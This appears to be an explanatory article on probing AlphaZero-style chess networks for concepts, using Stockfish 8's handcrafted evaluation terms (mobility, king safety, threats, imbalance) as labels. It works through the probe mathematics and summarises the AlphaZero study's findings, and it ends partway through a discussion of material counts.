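# Chess engine evaluation terms as concept labels for probing game-playing networks

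## How do you look for a chess concept inside a neural network?

Concept probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in the numbers it computes while processing an input. A researcher chooses a property of the input, trains a small separate model to predict it from those numbers, and treats good predictions as evidence that the network holds the property in readable form. In chess, researchers have used probing to test whether programs that taught themselves the game learned ideas human players already had names for, such as king safety (how exposed a king is to attack) and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Probing for king safety requires a king safety score for every position, which researchers have often taken from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that until 2020 judged positions with formulas its programmers wrote by hand.

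*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for this work. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, began with random play and the rules of chess and learned from 44 million games against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the program, which lost none of its 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it played above human level and had never seen a human game, so imitation could not explain any human concepts they found inside it.

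### What the network takes in and puts out

AlphaZero's network receives a position as a stack of 8×8 grids, or planes, with one cell for each square of the board. Twelve planes show where the pieces stand. Each covers one of the six piece types for one side, with a 1 on every square that holds such a piece and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, and another seven planes give the player's colour, the castling rights and two move counters. That makes 14 × 8 + 7 = 119 planes. No plane marks which squares a bishop attacks or whether a king is in danger, so the network has to compute any such information itself.

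The network has two outputs. Its policy head assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves (73 ways of moving from each of 64 squares), and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. Its value head gives the expected result of the game as a number from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

Each layer between the input and the output takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, called activations. The network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers, each with 256 planes of 8×8, or 16,384 activations per layer for every position. A layer copies what it received, adds the result of two convolutions (operations that combine each square with its immediate neighbours) and replaces negative numbers with zero. Since a convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, it takes several layers to connect a bishop on a1 with a piece it attacks on h8. Some chess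 properties should therefore become readable only partway through the network.

AlphaZero chooses moves with a Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the move its network rates most probable. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves with a high probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. At the end of the line, the network estimates the position's value and assigns probabilities to the next moves. After the simulations, AlphaZero chooses a move based on how often they visited each candidate. Training adjusts the policy head to match those visit counts and the value head to predict the game's result. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, which they describe as an attempt to capture the "intuitive" aspect of play.

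The design has changed since then. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) study Leela Chess Zero, which they call the strongest neural chess engine available today. Its network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 15 layers and 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. It still has a policy head and a value head, and a tree search still uses both, so researchers can probe it in the same way.

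### A concept as a function

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes the network's input and returns a number. Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

*c*(position) = 1 if the side to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous ones, such as Stockfish's total score for the position. The definition requires only a procedure that gives an answer for every position, so researchers must turn king safety into a formula before they can look for it in a network. The property does not have to matter to human players or help anyone win. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, included a concept they expected to be useless: whether exactly five pawns stand on dark squares.

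The formula also has to be quick to apply. For each continuous concept, McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to train a probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it, all from a large archive of recorded games. They needed that many because a probe on one layer has 16,384 weights. Given only 16,384 positions, a weighted sum with that many weights can normally match any set of labels exactly, so the match would not show that the layer encodes the concept. An expert who spent one minute labeling each of the 160,000 positions would need about 2,700 hours for a single concept.

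A chess engine can label positions quickly and with little effort. In its match against AlphaZero, Stockfish searched some 70 million positions a second. Silver and colleagues describe its handcrafted evaluation as a weighted sum of features that programmers chose. The evaluation is divided into terms for material, mobility, king safety and so on, each with its own score. McGrath and colleagues used the scores of these terms in Stockfish 8 as labels, alongside 116 simpler concepts they programmed themselves. Sandmann and colleagues still use Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016, partly so that others can compare results and partly because it has no successor. Stockfish's developers made a small neural network the main evaluation in 2020 and removed the handcrafted one in 2023.

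### Fitting the probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image recognition. They compare probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, since each probe measures one layer without changing the network.

The researcher first collects positions and computes the label of each. Next, the researcher runs every position through the trained network and stores the activations of one layer, *a*₁ to *a*₁₆₃₈₄. The probe's prediction is a weighted sum of these,

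prediction = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₆₃₈₄*a*₁₆₃₈₄ + *b*,

and fitting means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the average squared difference between prediction and label as small as possible. McGrath and colleagues add a penalty in proportion to the absolute size of the weights. This drives most weights to zero, so the probe has to make do with a small share of the activations. They set the strength of the penalty on the tuning positions. For a yes/no concept the weighted sum passes through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) follows much the same steps in the board game Hex, with labels that mark whether a board contains a given pattern.

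The score comes from positions that played no part in the fitting. For continuous labels it is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their mean).

Take a toy layer with two activations, and suppose the fit on the training positions came out as 2*a*₁ − *a*₂ + 1. Here are four held-out positions with invented mobility labels, whose mean is 2:

| Position | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Label | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
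|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 4 | −1 | −3 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared distances to 20, so r² = 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. A perfect probe would score 1, one that always answered 2 would score 0, and one that did worse than that would score below 0. Position C accounts for four fifths of the error because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

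For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues balance the data so that half the positions have the property, and report 2 × accuracy − 1. Random guessing gets half the answers right on average, so it scores 0. A bishop-pair probe that is right about three positions in four has an accuracy of 0.75 and a rescaled accuracy of 0.5. The rescaling gives yes/no and numeric concepts the same reference points at 0 and 1, but scores in between mean different things, because one measure counts correct answers and the other adds up squared errors.

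McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and at many points during training. The labels depend only on the position, and the probe is always trained the same way, so a difference in score between two layers has to come from the activations.

### Why a weighted sum

A chess position determines whether a player has the bishop pair. The network's input therefore already contains all the information about it, and no later layer can add any, so it seems odd to measure how much of that information a layer holds. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of computer code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph helps someone who has to run from the lion. On this view, a network's layers rearrange information into a form that a simple classifier can use, and a linear probe is simple enough to test for that form.

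The main argument against more powerful probes is that they could work out mobility for themselves from the placement of the pieces, so their success would be evidence about the probe. But a simpler probe can miss information that the network has. McGrath and colleagues imagine a plane that activates on the square of any queen the opponent is about to lose. The network would then have the full information, but a probe with few non-zero weights might use only the squares where queens are most often lost, and so score below 1. Researchers have not settled how complex a probe should be. Pálsson and Björnsson, who compared linear probes with small neural networks and decision trees, favour more complex ones.

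### Three sources of labels

A rule-defined concept follows exactly from the rules and the position. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained AlphaZero-style networks on 4×5 and 6×6 boards and probed them for such properties as being in check, having a checkmate available and being able to capture the enemy queen. A short program can decide each of these without judging what good play is, and it could label 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative positions per concept. But even labelling forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, can involve choices that the rules of chess do not dictate. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, restricted his examples in ways that were sensible for his purpose. His program accepts only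 non-capturing moves that attack both king and queen from a square that is "adequately defended", and he excluded forks by kings and queens.

An engine-defined label combines facts about the board with a judgement of how much they matter. For example, a rook either attacks an undefended bishop or doesn't, but Stockfish's programmers decided how much that attack is worth compared with a pawn that threatens a knight, and they tuned the values so that the program would win games. The label is perfectly reproducible, but it depends on the judgements built into one program. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of Stockfish 8 is arbitrary, since other engines and other versions of Stockfish would give different values, and that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to Stockfish's.

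Human annotation replaces the formula with a chess player's judgement, but it produces much smaller data sets than Stockfish, which can label any number of positions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a chess transformer for six strategic ideas, including knight outposts and control of the centre. They used a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme, and added 240 positions, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. Players rated above 2200 Elo labelled the added positions.

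Some recent work starts without labels. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, break Leela's computation into sparse components and examine what those do. *Chessformer* (2026) extracts features from a network that imitates human play, then interprets each one from the positions and squares that activate it most. Many of these features look like forks and pins. Researchers still need some idea of what counts as a fork to label a feature as one, but they need it after extracting the features instead of before.

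### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a probe predicts Stockfish's king-safety term from the tenth layer with an r² of 0.8. Then, on positions like those in the test set, a weighted sum of activations closely matches a number that Stockfish's programmers defined. McGrath and colleagues read such results as evidence that AlphaZero develops representations closely related to human concepts. They add that a high score is only a proxy, because the network may represent some other property that correlates with king safety, and the probe cannot distinguish the two.

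Belinkov (2021) raises a separate difficulty in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's use in language research. A probe is trained separately from the network, so its success does not show whether the network uses what the probe found. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this in chess by hiding concepts from a network during training and measuring how much weaker it played. They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. Even if a network did compute and use exactly the quantity the probe found, that would show only that it shares Stockfish's formula for king safety, which a strong player might not accept as a description of king safety.

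## What do a chess engine's handwritten evaluation terms measure?

Stockfish's programmers scored its evaluation terms in points so that the program could add them together and weigh a safer king against an extra pawn. A probe that predicts one of these terms therefore has to reproduce both what the term counts and how many points Stockfish gives for it.

### The thirteen terms

McGrath and colleagues took thirteen kinds of score from Stockfish 8, twelve for separate features and one for the position as a whole:

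| Term | What it scores |
|---|---|
| material | Each piece on the board, at a preset value that changes with the phase of the game |
| imbalance | The mix of piece types on the two sides, e.g. a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, connected, backward, blocked and weak pawns |
| knights | Knight placement, e.g. a bonus for an outpost with pawn protection |
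| bishops | Bishop placement, e.g. a penalty for standing on the same colour of square as pawns |
| rooks | Rook placement, e.g. a bonus for an open or half-open file |
| queens | Dangers to the queen, e.g. a penalty for exposure to a discovered attack |
| mobility | The number of squares the pieces attack |
| king_safety | Enemy pieces that attack squares near the king, and the pawns that shelter it |
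| threats | Hanging pieces, safe pawn advances that would attack a more valuable piece, rook attacks through another piece |
| passed_pawns | Pawns with no enemy pawn in their way, with a bonus that grows as they near promotion |
| space | Safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, ranks 2 to 4 |
| total | The whole position, with all the terms above |

Some of these terms are narrower than their names suggest. The space term covers only a block of twelve squares per side, so it doesn't measure what a player means by having no space on the queenside. The knights term excludes the number of squares the knights attack, which the mobility term covers.

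Stockfish's material score combines piece values with amounts that depend on the position, as McGrath and colleagues note. They programmed a plain piece count themselves, with the textbook values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. やねうら王's *Stockfish DD* (2015), a Japanese walk-through of the program's 2013 code, describes tables that give each piece a value for the square it stands on, regardless of where the kings are. Two studies that probe for "material" could therefore train on different labels.

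### White, Black and the phase of the game

Stockfish computes most terms once for each side. The "total" variant of a term is White's score minus Black's, so for threats in the middlegame

threats (total) = threats (White) − threats (Black).

A University of Vermont course page reproduces a middlegame evaluation from Stockfish that consists almost entirely of differences between the two sides' scores. For each term, the function scores the position, swaps the colours, scores it again and subtracts the second score from the first.

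AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so McGrath and colleagues replaced White and Black with "mine" and "opponent". If White leads by 38 points of mobility, the label is 38 when White is to move and −38 when Black is.

Terms also have separate scores for the middlegame and the endgame, because the same feature can matter more in one than in the other. An exposed king, for example, is a bigger problem while the opponent still has a queen. The phased value blends the two scores:

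phased = *p* × middlegame + (1 − *p*) × endgame

Here *p* is 1 while most of the pieces are on the board and falls to 0 as they come off. If a term scores 40 for the middlegame and 10 for the endgame, and *p* is 0.75, its phased value is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 10 = 32.5. The Chess Programming Wiki calls this a tapered evaluation. Without tapering, the score would jump when a position started to count as an endgame.

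Because *p* also depends on the position, a phased label mixes the feature with the stage of the game. If the players exchange rooks on the kingside, the phased score of a knight on the queenside can change even though the knight still attacks the same squares. A probe for phased mobility therefore has to recover some information about how many pieces are left.

McGrath and colleagues list 93 labels, fewer than the 117 there would be if all 13 terms had nine variants (White, Black and total, each for the middlegame, the endgame and the blend of the two). The count is consistent with nine terms having all nine variants and four having only three, because Stockfish reports only the difference between the sides for those four (9 × 9 + 4 × 3 = 93). They concentrate on the blended, or "phased", totals because Stockfish uses those to evaluate the position.

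### Mobility

Stockfish counts the squares that each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks and looks up a score for that count in a table. Each type of piece has its own table, with one entry for every possible count. A knight can attack at most eight squares, so its table needs nine entries, including one for zero. Marco Costalba, one of Stockfish's founders, cut the tables to 9 entries for a knight, 14 for a bishop, 15 for a rook and 28 for a queen, according to his September 2013 note on the change, which is reproduced on the Stockfish testing site Next Chess Move.

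Some attacked squares don't count. Stockfish's evaluation code from 2022 leaves out squares that enemy pawns attack, since a piece that went there would usually be lost to a pawn. It also leaves out squares that hold the side's own king or queen, its blocked pawns or pawns that have barely moved, along with any piece that shields the king from attack. For a knight, the remaining number of squares earns these scores:

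| Squares | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlegame | −62 | −53 | −12 | −3 | 3 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 37 |
| Endgame | −79 | −57 | −31 | −17 | 7 | 13 | 16 | 21 | 26 |

The programmers retuned the tables many times, and version 8 used the same method with different numbers. The tables use Stockfish's own units, and in the 2022 code about 200 units are worth one pawn in the endgame.

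The scores don't rise in equal steps. In the middlegame, increasing a knight's mobility from one square to two adds 41 points, while increasing it from seven to eight adds 9. The table penalises a trapped knight heavily and gives much smaller rewards for adding squares to a knight that already has many. A probe that recovered the exact number of squares for every piece would still make errors on this label unless it also captured the uneven steps.

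The term then adds up the scores of all the pieces. A trapped rook and two active bishops can have the same total as four moderately mobile pieces, although a chess player would describe the two groups differently.

### King safety

King safety is the most complicated of the thirteen terms. According to McGrath and colleagues, it depends on the number and types of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the strength of the pawn shelter, and penalties for things like standing on a side of the board without pawns. Later code computes the shelter from the pawns on the king's file and the two files closest to it. It also adds to the danger if the attacker has a safe check, which is one from a square where the defender can't simply take the checking piece.

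Stockfish first collects most of these signs of attack in a single number, the king danger, and then converts that number into a penalty. Abildskov, in *Question about king safety scaling*, a forum post by the developer of another chess engine, quotes the conversion from a version later than Stockfish 8:

middlegame penalty = danger² / 4096

endgame penalty = danger / 16

| King danger | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
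|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4 | 8 |
| 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 512 | 64 | 32 |
| 1024 | 256 | 64 |

When the danger doubles, the endgame penalty doubles and the middlegame penalty quadruples. The idea is that attackers are more dangerous together. A knight near the king that may achieve nothing alone can force mate with the help of a queen and a rook.

The danger number itself includes a multiplication. In the 2022 code, a knight that attacks the area around the king has a weight of 76, a bishop 46 and a rook 45, and the program multiplies the sum of the weights by the number of attackers. A knight and a bishop contribute 2 × (76 + 46) = 244, and adding a rook raises the contribution to 3 × (76 + 46 + 45) = 501. If nothing else affected the danger number, adding the rook would raise the middlegame penalty from 14 to 61, even though the rook has the smallest weight of the three.

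Chess Programming Wiki's *King Safety* gives another table derived from a Stockfish formula, with penalties in hundredths of a pawn. The penalty is 18 for an attack of strength 10, 68 for strength 20 and 260 for strength 40. It stays at 500 from strength 61 upward, so a dangerous attack and a crushing one can get the same penalty. The wiki recommends ignoring attacks by only two pieces when using tables of this kind.

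None of these calculations determines whether the attack works. Two positions with the same attackers and the same shelter can get the same king-safety score even if one is a forced mate and the other gives the defender a single saving move. Stockfish relies on its search to distinguish them.

The shape of the formula also affects what a probe learns. The attack part of the label is close to zero in quiet positions and very large in a few positions with a strong attack. Because r² is calculated from squared errors, those few positions can determine much of the score.

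### Threats and imbalance

The threats term adds a bonus for each pattern it finds from a fixed list. One pattern is a hanging piece, which the opponent attacks and nothing defends. Another is a pawn that can advance safely and would then attack a more valuable piece. Many patterns require several conditions at once. For example, defending a hanging bishop removes that bonus, even though the bishop is still under attack.

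Stockfish adds up the threats of both sides without considering whose turn it is. A hanging knight is almost certainly lost if the opponent moves next, but may be safe if its owner does. The bonus has to be a compromise between the two cases, so it describes neither well.

Imbalance depends only on how many pieces of each type the two sides have. Suppose White has *n*ᵢ pieces of type *i* and Black has *m*ᵢ. In the 2013 code, most of White's imbalance score comes from adding up products of these numbers:

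sum of *a*ᵢⱼ *n*ᵢ *n*ⱼ + sum of *b*ᵢⱼ *n*ᵢ *m*ⱼ

The constants *a* represent how well White's pieces work together, and the constants *b* represent how well they do against Black's. For instance, a positive *a* for knights and pawns makes each knight worth more when its side has more pawns. The formula treats a pair of bishops as an additional type of piece, so it can add a bonus for having both. Stockfish calculates the same sum for Black and subtracts it from White's.

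A linear probe can compute a piece count directly from the network's input, because the number of white knights is the sum of the plane that marks them. It can't compute imbalance this way, because imbalance depends on products such as the number of knights times the number of pawns, and no weighted sum of the planes gives that product for every position. The label therefore requires some computation beyond a weighted sum, but only multiplying counts, regardless of where the pieces stand.

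### A worked position

In one example endgame, White has a king on g1, a knight on e5 and pawns on a3, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a knight on a6 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. The scores below use the 2022 code.

White's knight attacks c4, c6, d3, d7, f3, f7, g4 and g6. Black's pawns on f7 and h7 attack g6, so that square doesn't count. The square f7 counts even though a black pawn stands there. The seven remaining squares are worth 28 points in the middlegame and 21 in the endgame.

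Black's knight attacks b4, b8, c5 and c7. White's pawn on a3 attacks b4, which leaves three squares and scores of −3 and −17. No other pieces count towards mobility, so White's advantage is

middlegame: 28 − (−3) = 31

endgame: 21 − (−17) = 38.

With only a knight left on each side, *p* is 0, and the phased mobility label is 38, a little under a fifth of a pawn. About half of that comes from Black's badly placed knight.

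The space term is exactly 0 in the same position, even though both sides have safe squares in the central area, because Stockfish computes space only when the pieces other than pawns have a combined value above 11,551. The two knights here total about 1,560. A space label of 0 can therefore mean either that the two sides have equal room by this measure, as in a full middlegame, or that Stockfish skipped the calculation, as in an endgame.

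### How programmers chose the constants

A change to one of these constants had to prove itself in games. In December 2015, the year before version 8, Alain Savard retuned the mobility scores. Until then, the scores for all four types of piece shared one pair of multipliers, 266 for the middlegame and 334 for the endgame. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20151222-1002* gives the new ones:

| Piece | Middlegame | Endgame |
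|---|---|---|
| Knight | 267 | 362 |
| Bishop | 249 | 328 |
| Rook | 298 | 353 |
| Queen | 265 | 358 |

Savard also shifted the scores by a point or two. A rook's freedom in the middlegame became 12 percent more valuable, and a bishop's became 6 percent less valuable. According to the note, the change passed a test at a short time control, but the note contains no argument about rooks or bishops. Passing the test means that the new version did well enough in a series of fast games.

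A later change to Stockfish corrected part of an error in king safety. The programmers had wanted a penalty that grows quickly in the middlegame and slowly in the endgame. But for a king danger below 256, the formula gave the endgame the larger penalty (as in the first row of the king-danger table above). Next Chess Move's *Raise kingDanger threshold and adjust constant term #2087* describes some of these penalties as inaccurate and "rather large". Raising the threshold at which the penalty starts removed part of the problem, but this correction narrowly failed its test because it didn't win enough games. It went into Stockfish only after the author combined it with a second adjustment. Testing changes this way is sensible for a program that has to win games, but it means that a known error could stay in the formula used for king safety labels.

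The search also handles some of what a human reader would expect the evaluation to cover. Suppose White's queen has just captured Black's queen and Black can recapture. A count of the pieces at that moment puts White a queen ahead. Stockfish avoids this mistake by searching through the exchange and applying the evaluation after the captures are over. McGrath and colleagues point out that the evaluation function therefore doesn't have to contain information that other parts of the program supply. Its terms can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange without making the program lose games, but a label taken at that moment includes the error.

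Evaluation terms also have to be fast to compute, because the program evaluates millions of positions a second. A more accurate term can make the program play worse if it slows the evaluation down. Programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, often use tables that score a piece by its position relative to the king. やねうら王 suggests that chess programs might also play better with such tables, but that the slower evaluation could outweigh the gain.

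A single constant also doesn't measure how much a feature matters to Stockfish's overall evaluation, because the best value for one term depends on the others. The Chess Programming Wiki warns programmers who tune an evaluation about hidden dependencies between features. For example, if the king-safety term already rewards a knight for standing near the enemy king, the best mobility bonus for that knight may be lower than it would be otherwise. The constants are chosen to win games in combination with one another and with the engine's search, so they often match a strong player's judgement but weren't chosen to do so.

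### From handwritten terms to a neural network

The Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish* page traces the engine to November 2008, when Costalba announced it as based on Tord Romstad's Glaurung 2.1. For the next twelve years, Stockfish's developers improved its evaluation by adding, removing and retuning handwritten terms.

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added NNUE, short for efficiently updatable neural network. NNUE is small enough to run inside Stockfish's fast search, and the program can update part of its calculation after a move instead of starting again. According to Stockfish's announcement, both the handcrafted and the network evaluations were available. By then the network had added around 100 Elo, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, enough for an expected score of about 64 percent against the older version. Later that month the developers made a hybrid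 the default. It used the network in positions with fairly balanced material and the handcrafted terms in the rest, where a quick count was usually enough. Version 12, released the same year, was the first official version with the network.

The handcrafted evaluation stayed in the program for a few more years. The wiki dates its removal to version 16, in 2023, while the release announcement, *Stockfish 16.1* (2024), places it in version 16.1, released in February 2024. The dates are compatible because the developers deleted the terms from the development version in 2023, after version 16 had come out, and 16.1 was the first official release without them.

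In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum user called amchess described the removal as a very bad idea. He wrote that the old terms were weaker than the network but corresponded to the elements that traditional strategy books discuss, and that a player could compare the two evaluations to see where "inhuman" play began. Researchers wanted the terms for much the same reason.

Current versions of Stockfish cannot replace version 8 because they lack its twelve separate terms. A 2025 copy of Stockfish's evaluation file has a simple material count and calls to the neural networks, with no score for king safety or mobility. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, introduced another network architecture. The overall score has also changed meaning. An advantage of 1.0 used to stand for one pawn, but Stockfish's developers now define it as a 50 percent chance of winning, because the network's evaluation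 is much less tied to material.

McGrath and colleagues (2021) used version 8 of Stockfish rather than a newer handcrafted evaluation because chess writers had compared that version with AlphaZero in detail. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) discusses how the two programs differ, including in how they value material. With labels from the same version, McGrath and colleagues could look inside AlphaZero's network for differences that Sadler and Regan had described from its games.

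## What did the AlphaZero study find with Stockfish's terms as labels?

McGrath and colleagues could predict many chess concepts from a weighted sum of AlphaZero's activations, including most of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. Strangely, they could predict three of Stockfish's terms best from the trained network's early layers, and much less well from the later layers, which are closer to the choice of move. The study came out as a preprint in November 2021 and a year later in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with some of its conclusions worded more cautiously.

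### Positions from human games

The researchers picked 100,000 games at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess software company. They computed the labels and the network's activations for every position in those games, then removed duplicate positions. Thousands of games begin with the same moves, so without this step the same opening positions would have appeared in both the training set and the test set.

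They drew the 160,000 positions needed for each continuous concept from what remained. They sampled positions rather than whole games, and there were only 100,000 games, so many games must have supplied more than one position. Two positions from the same game often share most of their pawn structure, so some test positions resembled training positions. That may have raised the scores a little, but it's unlikely to explain differences between layers, because every layer's probe used the same positions. For yes/no concepts, balancing the data left fewer positions to choose from, and the smallest training set had 50,363.

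Using a fixed set of human games kept the positions the same throughout AlphaZero's training, whereas positions from its own games would have changed as its play changed. But the scores describe positions humans reach, which may differ from those AlphaZero reaches by itself.

The researchers trained the network for a million steps, each adjusting its weights on a batch of 4,096 self-play positions. They saved copies of the network during training and probed those copies.

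### What the sparsity penalty buys and costs

To fit a probe for a continuous concept, the researchers minimised

(1/*N*) × sum of (prediction − label)² + λ × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₁₆₃₈₄| + |*b*|)

where *N* is the number of training positions. The second part is called an L1 penalty, and λ sets how much each unit of weight costs. For continuous concepts the researchers tried λ = 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, and for yes/no concepts 0.01 and 0.1. They kept whichever value worked best on the tuning positions.

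In the simple case where the activations are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, as does the label, the penalty moves every weight towards zero by λ/2. Weights within λ/2 of zero become exactly zero. If a single activation equals the label, its weight would be 1 without the penalty. With λ = 0.01 it is 0.995, and r² is still almost exactly 1.

If the label is instead the sum of 10,000 activations, each multiplied by 0.01, the same penalty halves every weight to 0.005. The remaining error is 10,000 × 0.005² = 0.25, so r² is 0.75. Without a penalty, a weighted sum of either layer's activations could reproduce the label exactly, for an r² of 1.

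A high score is therefore more informative with this penalty than without it. The probe can't succeed by combining thousands of weak signals, so the concept must be available from relatively few activations. McGrath and colleagues call it striking that a small fraction of each layer was often enough. They take this as a sign that parts of the network specialise in ways that align to some degree with human concepts.

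The penalty makes a low score ambiguous. The layer may lack the concept, or it may spread the concept over so many activations that the penalty keeps the probe from using them all. The penalty's effect also depends on the label's units. If a label is in hundredths of a pawn instead of whole pawns, the same λ has a hundredth of the effect. It is therefore safer to compare scores for one concept across layers than to compare scores for different concepts in the same layer.

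### Plots of layer by training step

For each concept and saved network, the researchers fitted 21 separate probes, one on the input and one on each of the 20 layers. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface, which they call a what-when-where plot, with depth in the network along one axis, training steps along the other and the probe's score as the height. Two edges of each plot serve as baselines, since layer 0 is the raw input and step 0 is an untrained network.

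If the surface rises with training steps, the concept became easier to read as AlphaZero learned. If it rises with depth, later layers make the concept easier to read, and if it levels off with depth, further layers add nothing that helps the probe.

In the journal version, McGrath and colleagues relate r² to predictive V-information, the amount of information that an observer with limited computing ability can extract. This amount is proportional to the r² of the best weighted sum if the observer can only compute weighted sums. A probe with a sparsity penalty doesn't necessarily find the best weighted sum, so its r² is more a lower bound than an exact measurement.

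### What rose, and when

The results for the trained network fall into several patterns:

| Concept | Label from | Score through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8 | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Side to move is in check | Own program | Rises over the early layers |
| Side to move can capture the queen | Own program | Rises over the early layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Own program | Rises through the whole network |
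| Threats | Stockfish 8 | Peaks early, then falls |
| Material (middlegame) | Stockfish 8 | Peaks early, then falls |
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8 | Peaks early, then falls |
| One side's piece count | Own program | High everywhere, including the input |
| Difference in piece count | Own program | Rises with depth |
| Pawns on the same colour as a bishop | Own program | Low even at its best |

Early in training, a probe could recover almost nothing of Stockfish's total score from the network. The probe's r² began to climb substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error was about half the standard deviation of the label. That is a close match for a network that never saw Stockfish. However, the total includes material, so a probe that could read only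 which side was ahead in material would still predict part of the score. The best probe used layer 10 after a million steps, so Stockfish's score became no easier to read in the last ten layers. This probe's largest errors were in positions where a queen was about to be captured.

Probe scores for many other concepts stayed low until about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly, with most of the gain in the first ten layers. AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. The network saved at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one saved at 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared the games before he saw the other results. He judged that the network's understanding of material went from crude at 16,000 steps to solid at 32,000. He saw king safety as the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps.

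Kramnik's judgement is useful because it doesn't depend on probes. But when dozens of concepts become easier to read from the network as its play improves, we can't tell from the timing which concepts made it stronger. The timing would look much the same if some concepts became readable as a by-product of others.

The scores for check, queen captures and threats increased over the first few layers, as expected if the network computes possible moves there. Stockfish's threats term scored relatively low, while two narrower concepts, whether a queen can be captured and whether the opponent threatens mate, scored high. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value the various threats differently from Stockfish, or may represent them across more activations than the probe's sparsity penalty allows it to use. They partly favour the second explanation because the probes could detect specific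 threats accurately.

The mate-threat label records whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, and its score kept rising through the last layers. In the preprint, the researchers conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without the tree search. In the journal version, they write only that some one-step planning is "arguably" encoded. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since a network could also learn to recognise common mating patterns without considering individual moves.

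The number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop scored low even at its peak, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among these low-scoring concepts. The researchers suspect that the sparsity penalty lowered their scores, because there are more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to cover them. If so, the low scores are weak evidence that AlphaZero doesn't compute these concepts. A second fit with a weaker penalty could help test this explanation.

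The researchers repeated the probing on a second AlphaZero network, trained from a different random start, and found the results stable. This stability is informative because separate training runs can produce networks that play differently. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent. The concept scores were evidently less sensitive to the random start than the choice of opening was.

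### Why a difference is harder to read than a count

A probe could predict either side's material from any layer, at any point in training, and even from the raw input, but it could predict the difference in material only after training. This looks wrong at first, because a probe that can predict both numbers should be able to subtract one from the other.

A weighted sum of the inputs can count material exactly, but the penalty on its weights is large. To count White's material, a probe needs a weight of 1 on each of the 48 squares where a white pawn can stand, 3 on each of the 64 knight squares, 3 for bishops, 5 for rooks and 9 for queens. These weights add up to 48 + 64 × (3 + 3 + 5 + 9) = 1,328, so even the smallest λ, 0.003, gives a penalty of about 4. To compute the difference between White's and Black's material, the probe also needs the same weights for Black with a minus sign, which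 doubles the penalty to about 8.

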